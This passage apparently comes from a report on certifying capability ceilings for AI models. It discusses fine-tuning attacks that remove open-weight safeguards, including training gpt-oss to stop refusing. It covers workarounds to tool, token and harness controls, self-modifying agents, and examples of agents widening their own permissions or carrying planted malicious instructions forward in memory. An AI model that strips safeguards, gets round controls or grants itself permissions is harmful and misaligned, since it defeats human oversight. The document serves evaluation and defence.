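λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ).

L₁ is low if the model remains ignorant of the restricted material after an attack, and E averages this over the simulated attacks. L₂ is low if the model remains good at everything else, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. When L₁ rewarded the model for making large errors on the restricted material, the model learned to block the first few steps of an attack but not the later ones. When L₁ rewarded uncertainty instead, the model resisted throughout the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues reported resistance to hundreds of steps, in tests with up to 26 variants of attack.

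Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that such results were fragile. They took a model protected by TAR that scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, no better than guessing, and repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random elements of the training. The original evaluation had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and one raised the score to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before it had any safeguard. An attacker can keep the best run, so an average across runs overstates the protection.

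They also fine-tuned the protected model on text that the safeguard was not meant to affect, and the model's score on the hazardous questions largely recovered. That text did not contain the restricted knowledge, so the model must have retained it. A second defence, RepNoise, largely failed after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples.

*TamperBench* (2026) proposes a common set of tests to replace such one-off comparisons, covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of attack. It notes that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. Readers of a certificate that relies on tamper resistance therefore need to know whether the developer or an outside tester ran the attacks.

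#### Knowledge that the model never had

The alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full dataset and others on a filtered one. Their simplest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, about 8% of the total. The models trained on filtered data did as well on general tests as the one trained on the full dataset, but much worse on questions about hazardous biology.

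O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the other models' safeguards.

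How much protection this gives depends on what an attacker lacks. The post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200, and O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is "not a very large amount" of training. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, and note that their dataset was part of a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. But if someone publishes a suitable dataset, other attackers only have to pay for the computing.

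Oxford's less careful announcement quotes Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiments support a narrower claim about particular attacks of a particular length.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with the abstracts. An attacker may not even need to change the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

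Filtering also has practical difficulties. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. Harmful passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies removing individual tokens instead. *Beyond Data Filtering* favours training that steers harmful knowledge into a designated group of weights, which the developer then removes. It cites experiments in which this worked with only half of the harmful examples labelled, because what the model learned from the unlabelled ones partly ended up in the same weights.

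#### Results from 2026

Research in 2026 has strengthened the case for acting early in training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises studies in which undoing the effects of data filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing later safeguards. One of these, by Rathi and Radford, tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. This is encouraging, but these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

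In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered data and regularly paused to adjust its weights to make it worse at the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. An attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring a 1-billion-weight model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

A theoretical objection applies to all such measurements. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats training as a channel that carries information from data to weights. If the filter is complete, the weights contain no information about the particular documents it removed. But this does not determine how fast the model will learn the subject later, because permitted data may teach related skills and the arrangement of the weights also affects the speed of learning.

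The paper demonstrates this on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Rewriting some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs made it relearn more slowly than the strongly filtered model, even though it still had the knowledge. Slow relearning therefore does not prove ignorance, and an attacker who recognised this kind of rewriting could presumably reverse it. A certificate that cites a number of fine-tuning steps should present it as the result of a named attack, since the number is not a fixed property of the model.

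It is also unclear how much filtering could help keep the model below the cybersecurity ceiling in the example. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but says that research has not established which training content leads to which capabilities. Hazardous virology is fairly separate from other subjects, whereas hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming and the ability to persist through long tasks, which developers train their models to have. Removing instructions for known attacks would therefore probably limit a model's hacking ability less than removing virology papers limits its ability in hazardous virology.

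### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer that can't prevent changes to its model can at least try to find out how bad they could be. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own training methods to further train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

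The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden string, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

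Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level.

The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they remained below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Further elicitation methods added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set, which an attacker might manage offline but would struggle to make unnoticed on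 a live system.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

The study also warns that partial filtering may have little effect. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology sources when training gpt-oss, yet the model performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. The results in *Deep Ignorance* came from much more thorough removal.

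Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public documents that leading open-weight developers thoroughly test what their models can do without safeguards.

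### Whether open weights rule out a certificate

There is a simple argument that nobody can certify the capabilities of an open-weight model. Anyone can train it further, no known safeguard survives unlimited training, and the developer can't see or reverse the changes. An attacker with enough money could use the released model as the starting point for a much better one. An upper limit on what the model can become would therefore be false or meaningless.

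I think this is right about claims that set no limit on an attacker's resources, but a certificate can specify a budget. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards* makes a useful comparison with burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A developer could similarly certify that testers with $2 million for computing and data, using the methods available on 1 December 2026, could not raise an open-weight model's score above 20%.

 

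A claim that a model resists fine-tuning attacks up to a given budget loses value as methods and data improve. If the cost of achieving a given result by fine-tuning halved every year, for example, an attack that the testers skipped because it cost slightly over $2 million at signing would cost about $500,000 two years later. A newly published dataset could reduce the cost much faster. The original statement would still be true, but it would become a less reliable guide to what attackers can do now.

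The test can also miss capabilities the model already has when it is tested. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. They used simple harnesses and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Even a test with a seven-figure budget gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so a capability ceiling for an open-weight model needs a safety margin, just as one for a hosted model does.

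A certificate still needs a ceiling even if it compares the model with others. OpenAI gave weight to evidence that other open-weight models already performed at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. But Wallace and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. A certificate that promises only "no worse than what is already available" would permit every release in such a series.

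If the claim fails, the developer of a hosted model can restrict or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can withdraw only the certificate, because copies of the model stay in circulation. The open-weight developer can therefore certify a dated result for a stated budget, but it has no good basis for promising that every copy will stay below a capability ceiling for 24 months. A deployer can still make that promise about its own copy.

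### The certificate's line on weights

The assistant in the example is a hosted model, so the developer can make the stronger promise. The employer has no need to fine-tune a tool for drafting and summarising, and ruling it out avoids having to test extra versions. The employer's chosen tester does need to fine-tune a copy to check the ceiling, and can do so on the developer's computers. The fourth line reads:

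> 4. The developer will not publish the assistant's weights, alter them except under line 3, or let any customer fine-tune the version that the employer uses. Testers may fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's computers, and the developer will delete it after the test. If the developer learns that someone has taken a copy of the weights, it will tell the employer within five business days.

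The promise about theft depends on the developer noticing a theft, so the employer should also ask how the developer monitors access to the weights. The developer has full control over whether it keeps its promise not to alter the weights, but the employer cannot yet check whether it has.

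## Limiting tools, harnesses and computing power

Keeping the weights fixed, as the fourth line of the certificate requires, does not keep the system's capability fixed. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same model's best result as 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

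The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The model can carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep, and has to decide for itself what is worth writing down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it shortens long conversations by a process called compaction, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

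| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

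The Provider Adapter cost less than the Standard harness at every effort level, so a spending limit would not have prevented the higher score. A limit on reasoning would not have prevented it either, since even at low effort Astra scored 98.0% with the Provider Adapter, compared with 17.5% in the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, where the settings were again retained reasoning and compaction. The harness's effect is easy to miss when people compare models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

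### Measuring gains in training compute

A post-training enhancement is any technique that raises what a system can do after the main training is over. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sort these techniques into five kinds:

- tools, such as a web browser or calculator
- prompting, such as showing the model a few solved examples
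- scaffolding, meaning programs that organise the model's work, for instance by splitting a task among several copies
- solution choice, where the model produces many answers and the system picks one
- data, meaning better examples for fine-tuning

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues convert each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches performance p, and an enhancement raises this to p*. If a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach p*, then

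compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions was more than 20. On translation the gain was roughly 1, meaning no improvement, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

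Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though some enhancements made the model up to 100 times more expensive to run.

The certificate's existing lines would catch fine-tuning like Toolformer's, but not a user who pastes a few solved examples into a prompt. Adding such examples produced a gain of more than 26 on one test of language understanding and about 2 on two others.

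Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that the researchers whose results they used may have chosen tests that favored the new technique. They have little confidence in any single estimate but think the overall pattern is informative. The measure also doesn't work when a model can't do a task at all without the enhancement. No amount of training lets a model without a network connection scan a server, so for hacking it often makes more sense to compare one harness with another.

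### Results since 2023

Researchers have since made that comparison by changing the harness while holding the model and the tasks fixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found differences of up to 28 percentage points for a single model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on a coding benchmark: 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

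Some of these differences may be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing one harness setting moved a score by 27 points, but each score came from only 15 tasks, and repeating a run could move a score by 13 points.

It would help certifiers if more capable models depended less on their harness, but the evidence for this is mixed, so developers can't count on it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a range across harnesses of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Opus 4 and 4.5, though the second range combines two models. Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness but found otherwise. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured harnesses on the harder questions.

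The certificate also cannot rely on another model's results. *SciWorkBench* (2026) tested four models in two harnesses on scientific work, and neither harness was consistently better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a new harness can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. Ability can therefore change while the total score stays the same, so testers for the example certificate should compare results task by task after any change to the harness.

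Harnesses can also let a model do things that it could not learn to do alone. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to reproduce, without a harness, what a model of the same size achieved with one, but the trained models fell short. The paper's mathematical explanation is that a harness that runs a search can solve problems that a model limited to a short chain of reasoning cannot. This explanation depends on an unproven assumption in complexity theory. Larger models, longer reasoning or simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. A tester who fine-tunes a copy of the assistant should therefore also run that copy in a strong harness.

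Building a harness no longer takes much expertise. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote harnesses for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the best of these raised its accuracy substantially across 3,900 test items. Stronger models wrote better harnesses than GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself.

### Whether gains multiply

Suppose the developer in the example has tested smaller versions of its model and estimates that a model would reach the 20% ceiling with 10 times the training compute of the system it tested. One enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would leave the assistant below the ceiling by a factor of two in compute. Two such enhancements would have a combined gain of 25 if their gains multiplied fully, which would take the assistant well past the ceiling.

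The gains from two techniques may not multiply fully, because both can fix the same mistakes. For example, a harness might take a majority vote among several answers and then have a second model check the winner. Both steps would catch careless slips, so the second has less left to correct. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish like this, but they found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together. The largest gains in their survey came from combinations, although they doubt the individual figures.

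Some techniques may also help each other. A browser lets a model find a description of a security hole, and a tool for running code lets it test whether the hole is there. In the example, the second enhancement only has to double the gain from the first to reach the ceiling. The developer should therefore test likely combinations, and assume that gains multiply for any it does not test.

### Longer reasoning and more attempts

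Extra computing power while the model runs can raise performance as much as an enhancement can. It allows the model to make repeated attempts, or a single long attempt in which it notices a mistake and tries something else.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this undermines rules based on training compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computing, counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

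effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in compute at the time of use.

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold, would perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ if someone used 10,000 times as much computing power to run it. Regulators could count the computing power used to run a model toward the threshold, but whether a model exceeded it would then depend partly on how people use the model. A certificate for one employer's assistant can address this more easily because it can include a limit on that computing power.

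By Ord's rule, using about 27 times as much computing power per task would use up the whole tenfold margin in the example. The rule is rough, and Ord notes that many methods plateau, after which extra computing power has no effect.

For hacking, that plateau seems far off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, much as METR does for coding, but at an 80% success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best current models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8% of the tasks only became solvable at 10 million tokens or more. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

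*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these results, covers seven benchmarks. On the cybersecurity exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

According to AISI, extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't.

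In one comparison, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger computing budget raised scores on a set of hacking exercises but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive work. Hacking, the skill the employer wants to limit, is thus among the skills that benefit most from extra computing.

### Connections to other systems

A system's surroundings also include other systems that feed it information or act on what it produces. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European regulatory think tank, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical hospital. Four vendors supply one AI system each, and each system has passed its own assessment:

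- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches for deterioration after surgery. It raises the alarm sooner for A's high-risk patients and later for the others, to reduce false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's predictions.

The vendor of System A then retrains it on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so on its own it probably needs no new approval. But the patients A labels "high risk" are now a different group from the one on which the other vendors tested B and C. If A now rates some elderly patients as lower-risk, for instance, C will raise the alarm about them later. C can perform worse even though nobody has changed it, and D then allocates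 beds using worse predictions.

In the hospital example a connection makes a system worse, but connections can also make a system more capable. Suppose the employer's assistant can save files to a shared folder, and the IT department later installs a program that automatically runs any script in that folder. The assistant can now run code, even though its weights, harness and list of tools have not changed since the test. The developer may not know about the new program.

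CERRE describes a related case in which a provider gives a general-purpose assistant planning abilities and external tools. Once connected to an organisation's information systems, the assistant may contribute to decisions that nobody deliberately deployed it for.

### Controls and their weaknesses

The developer in the example runs both the model and the harness, so it can enforce most limits itself. It would have much less control if the employer bought direct access to the model and built its own harness. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers in that position monitor the model's inputs and outputs, restrict features and limit how often customers can use the model.

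A closed tool list names every tool the assistant may use, and the harness blocks everything else. For drafting and summarising, the assistant needs to open documents, save them and search the employer's files. Without code execution and open web access, it doesn't get the feedback that makes extra computing so useful for hacking. Staff lose some convenience, since the assistant can't look up a recent court ruling or run a calculation to check a budget table.

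A list of permitted tools offers little protection if one of them can do almost anything. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own planning and search programs for each game. A supplier can also add functions to a tool without changing the tool's name, so the list should specify versions. An employee can stand in for a missing tool by running the assistant's code on another computer and pasting back the error messages. This is slow, but no tool list prevents it.

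Spending caps limit the computing available for each task or person. The developer can enforce them on its own servers, and should set them in tokens, because a cap in dollars allows more computing whenever prices fall. Even a cap of 500,000 tokens per person per day could interrupt ordinary office work. A 300-page report may contain 200,000 tokens, and the model has to process it again for each follow-up question, so an employee could reach the cap after two questions.

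The same cap does little to stop a patient user. By saving notes between sessions, one employee could spend 50 million tokens on a single problem in 100 days, and ten employees working together could do it in ten days. Testers should therefore base their budget on what a determined group could accumulate. Spending 50 million tokens on each of 300 tasks would take 15 billion tokens, which is expensive. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, but for now a small test budget gives only a lower bound on what the system can do.

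When instructions are locked, only the developer can change the standing text that sets how the assistant behaves. Small changes to this part of a harness can matter. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models followed banking conduct rules, and one model complied in 93.6% of cases when the harness included a reviewer but in 82.1% when the model had to search for the rules. Locking also prevents the legal and communications departments from each adapting the assistant to their work. Users can still type "think step by step" or paste in solved examples, so the capability test has to include such prompts.

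Approved integrations are the hardest control for the developer to enforce alone. The developer can make the assistant refuse connections that aren't on a list, but only the employer knows what happens in the connected systems. The employer's IT department therefore has to report changes to those systems, including updates by other vendors, and wait for a new test before adding a connection. That delay will tempt people to use workarounds such as the shared folder. A developer may want to exclude every unreported change from the certificate, but a large organisation will always have some, so the exclusion could leave the employer with no protection.

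Because of these weaknesses, the employer needs to know how much the controls limit the assistant's capabilities. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends treating the harness as part of the system when evaluating a deployed system, and testing several harnesses when evaluating the model itself. The employer needs to do both. If the assistant scores 8% in its own harness and 12% with code tools and a large budget, it would stay under the 20% ceiling even if the controls failed. If the second score is 45%, staying under the ceiling depends almost entirely on the controls.

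### What developers' safety policies promise

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company considers how later enhancements could raise a model's capabilities. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less on it, and the highest score was 50%, which Anthropic and Microsoft both received.

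Microsoft had committed to retesting its models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic's policy accounted for enhancements that were already widely accessible. Most of the other policies set no regular schedule for repeating capability tests.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies, which may differ from their practices. Companies also revise these policies, so the 2025 scores may not match the current versions. But a customer can only hold a developer to its promises, and most had promised very little on this point. The employer should therefore put its own schedule for new tests in the certificate. Testing every six months, the interval in Microsoft's policy, would mean three further tests before a 24-month certificate ends.

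### The certificate's line on surroundings

The first line of the certificate sets a ceiling for the assistant in its named harness, so a tester who adds tools is no longer testing that claim. The fifth line limits how far the working assistant can move away from those conditions, and tells the employer what would happen if it did:

> 5. The assistant will have only the listed tools, in the listed versions, and will not be able to run code or browse the open web. It will process at most 500,000 tokens per person per day. Only the developer can change its standing instructions. It will connect only to the listed systems. The employer will report changes to those systems, and the developer will repeat the test before the assistant uses a new or changed connection. In months 6, 12 and 18, the developer will also test the same weights with code tools and 50 million tokens per task, and give the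 employer the score.

The developer can enforce the limits on tools, tokens and instructions through its own servers, but it relies on the employer to report connections. If the IT department forgets to mention a new program, the stated ceiling could become false without either side noticing.

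## Systems that modify themselves

The first five lines of the certificate restrict changes that people make. Some AI systems also change themselves as they work. They can alter their stored memories and skills, the code of their own harness, or their weights. The developer may then have nothing to announce, because nobody at the company decided on a change.

### Stored memories and skills

A memory is text that the system saves and later puts back into the model's prompt. A skill is a set of written instructions or a short program that the system saves and can reuse. Qin and colleagues describe ASPIRE, an NVIDIA agent that controls robots by writing programs. It learns from records of its own attempts and keeps the programs that pass testing. This raised its success rate on long tasks it had not seen before from 4% to 31%, with no human involved.

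A memory can also change what a system will do. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot that stores the harmless correction "the glass shelf flexes, grip lower". If it later generalises this to "override grip limits when uncertain", it has acquired a permission that nobody granted. Similarly, an office assistant told to leave the privacy notice off one urgent letter could start leaving it off others. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that temporary workarounds can become standing rules, and that malicious instructions planted in one task can persist into later ones.

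Wei and colleagues distinguish stored text that existing software reads from changes to the software itself. On a spreadsheet benchmark they cite, the small model GPT-5.4-nano initially scored 29.9%. Two methods of automatically improving its skills raised its score to 51.6% and 66.2% respectively, and revising its harness code as well raised it to 77.6%. The larger GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower, at 76.2%, with the first skill method, although the comparison doesn't equalise costs.

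### Changes to the harness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own code. It started with a language model, a tool for running commands and a simple file editor. Each round had four steps:

1. The software picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent read the logs of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code, which produced a new agent.
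3. The new agent attempted a set of coding tasks.
4. If it ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The new features included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, making several attempts at a task, and having a model choose the best attempt. The agents could not change the model's weights or the rules for choosing and archiving agents.

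The improved harness, which had evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also raised the share of tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved, from 19.0% with the original harness to 59.5%. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents, so a poor result for the current version doesn't rule out more capable descendants.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler loop. A model works through a set of tasks, and the software groups failures that share a cause. The same model then proposes small changes to its harness, and the software tests each one. It keeps a change if scores rise on at least one of two sets of tasks and fall on neither. The model gets records of its attempts on the first set but not the second. On a test of command-line work, the method raised three models' scores on the second set by 14 to 21 points. Those scores are probably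 somewhat inflated, because the software also used the second set to decide which changes to keep.

These systems mostly bring out ability that the model already has. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains how the software can distinguish a harness fault from a limit of the model. If the model identifies the right fix but a tool rejects its format, the harness is at fault. If the tools work and every attempt still fails, the model probably lacks the knowledge, and the software proposes no change. Fixing harness faults is much the same work as elicitation. The testers in the example stop after 200 or 400 person-hours, but a harness that improves itself can continue this work for as long as the employer uses it.

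### Changes to the weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage of text, the model writes a list of statements that follow from it. A training program fine-tunes the model on the list, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The researchers rewarded the model for lists that led to better answers, so it learned to write more useful ones.

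After two rounds of this, a model with 7 billion weights answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, up from 32.7% without any training on the passage. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised the score to only 33.5%, and adding statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%. In another experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from the original ARC benchmark. It succeeded 72.5% of the time, but the researchers already knew it could solve all eight test puzzles with the right training, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would do on puzzles in general.

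*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle modify itself with any code, but that in SEAL the model supplies only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure updates the model.

| System | What it changed | What stayed fixed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | Weights, rules for choosing and archiving agents | SWE-bench (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
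| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | As above | Polyglot, coding in several languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Self-Harness, MiniMax M2.5 | Harness | Weights, scoring | Terminal-Bench 2.0, second set | 40.5% | 61.9% |
| Self-Harness, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Harness | As above | As above | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Self-Harness, GLM-5 | Harness | As above | As above | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| SEAL, 7 billion weights | Weights | Updating procedure | Questions without the passage | 32.7% | 47.0% |
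| SEAL, 1 billion weights | Weights | Updating procedure | Eight ARC puzzles | 0% | 72.5% |

SEAL gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages as it trained on new ones. An assistant that trained itself on office letters could lose other abilities in the same way. Its refusals might weaken too, since fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage, and an office rarely has these. The employer's assistant is therefore more likely to change by saving memories.

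### Why a version number stops identifying the system

A version number identifies what the developer released. If the system then changes its memory or harness, neither the version number nor a fingerprint of the weights changes. An inspector who checked only the weights of the Darwin Gödel Machine would have found no difference between the agent that scored 20% and the one that scored 50%.

If the weights change, the fingerprint no longer matches after the first update. The mismatch shows that the weights have changed, but not whether the change matters. Copies of the same release also become different from one another. An assistant that kept a separate memory for each of the employer's 5,000 staff would soon exist in 5,000 configurations, and testing one would not show what the others could do.

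Qin and colleagues propose identifying a learning system by its permissions instead. The operator writes down the system's purpose, authority and permitted types of action, then computes a digest, or digital fingerprint, of that document. Learning doesn't change the digest, but any wider permission needs the operator's signature and produces a new digest. This suits a claim about permitted uses but not one about capabilities, because the scheme is designed to let competence grow without limit. The assistant could exceed the 20% ceiling while its digest stayed the same.

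### Whether a self-modifying system can be certified at all

There is an argument that nobody can certify a system that rewrites its own code. It relies on a theorem published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, and goes as follows:

1. A system that can rewrite itself in a general-purpose programming language could become any program.
2. Whether a program stays below a capability ceiling depends on what it does, not on how its code is written. Some programs stay below the ceiling and others don't.
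3. By Rice's theorem, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has a behavioural property of this kind.
4. Certifying the system would require such a procedure, because the system could become any program.
5. Therefore, nobody can certify the system.

The first premise is reasonable for a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which writes its code in Python and could in principle write any program a computer can run.

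The third premise follows from an earlier result by Alan Turing. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program ever prints the word "attack". Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P silently and prints "attack" once P finishes. The new program prints the word only if P finishes, so the procedure would also reveal whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

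The fourth premise is wrong because a certifier doesn't have to reach a correct verdict on every program. It can approve the changes it can verify and refuse all others, including harmless ones it can't assess. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out building a particular system that can run only changes approved by such a gate. The simplest gate refuses every change, and a slightly more permissive one might let the assistant choose only the length and layout of its summaries. The system must not be able to alter or bypass the gate, or the first premise applies again.

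The example certificate also makes a narrower claim than those Rice's theorem covers. Its test has 300 tasks, and if each attempt has a token limit, testers can run them all. They may still miss a capability because of limits that apply to any test, but those limits are unrelated to Rice's theorem.

#### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict condition for self-modification. His Gödel machine, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goal. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the machine needs proofs only for the changes it makes and skips any change it can't prove useful.

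No practical system proves that a change to itself will be beneficial before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that nobody can prove this about an AI system without restrictive assumptions. For example, a new tool for running tests seems likely to help a coding agent, but it may confuse a model that learned to work with a different tool. Nobody has the precise mathematical description of the model, its tasks and its users that a proof would need.

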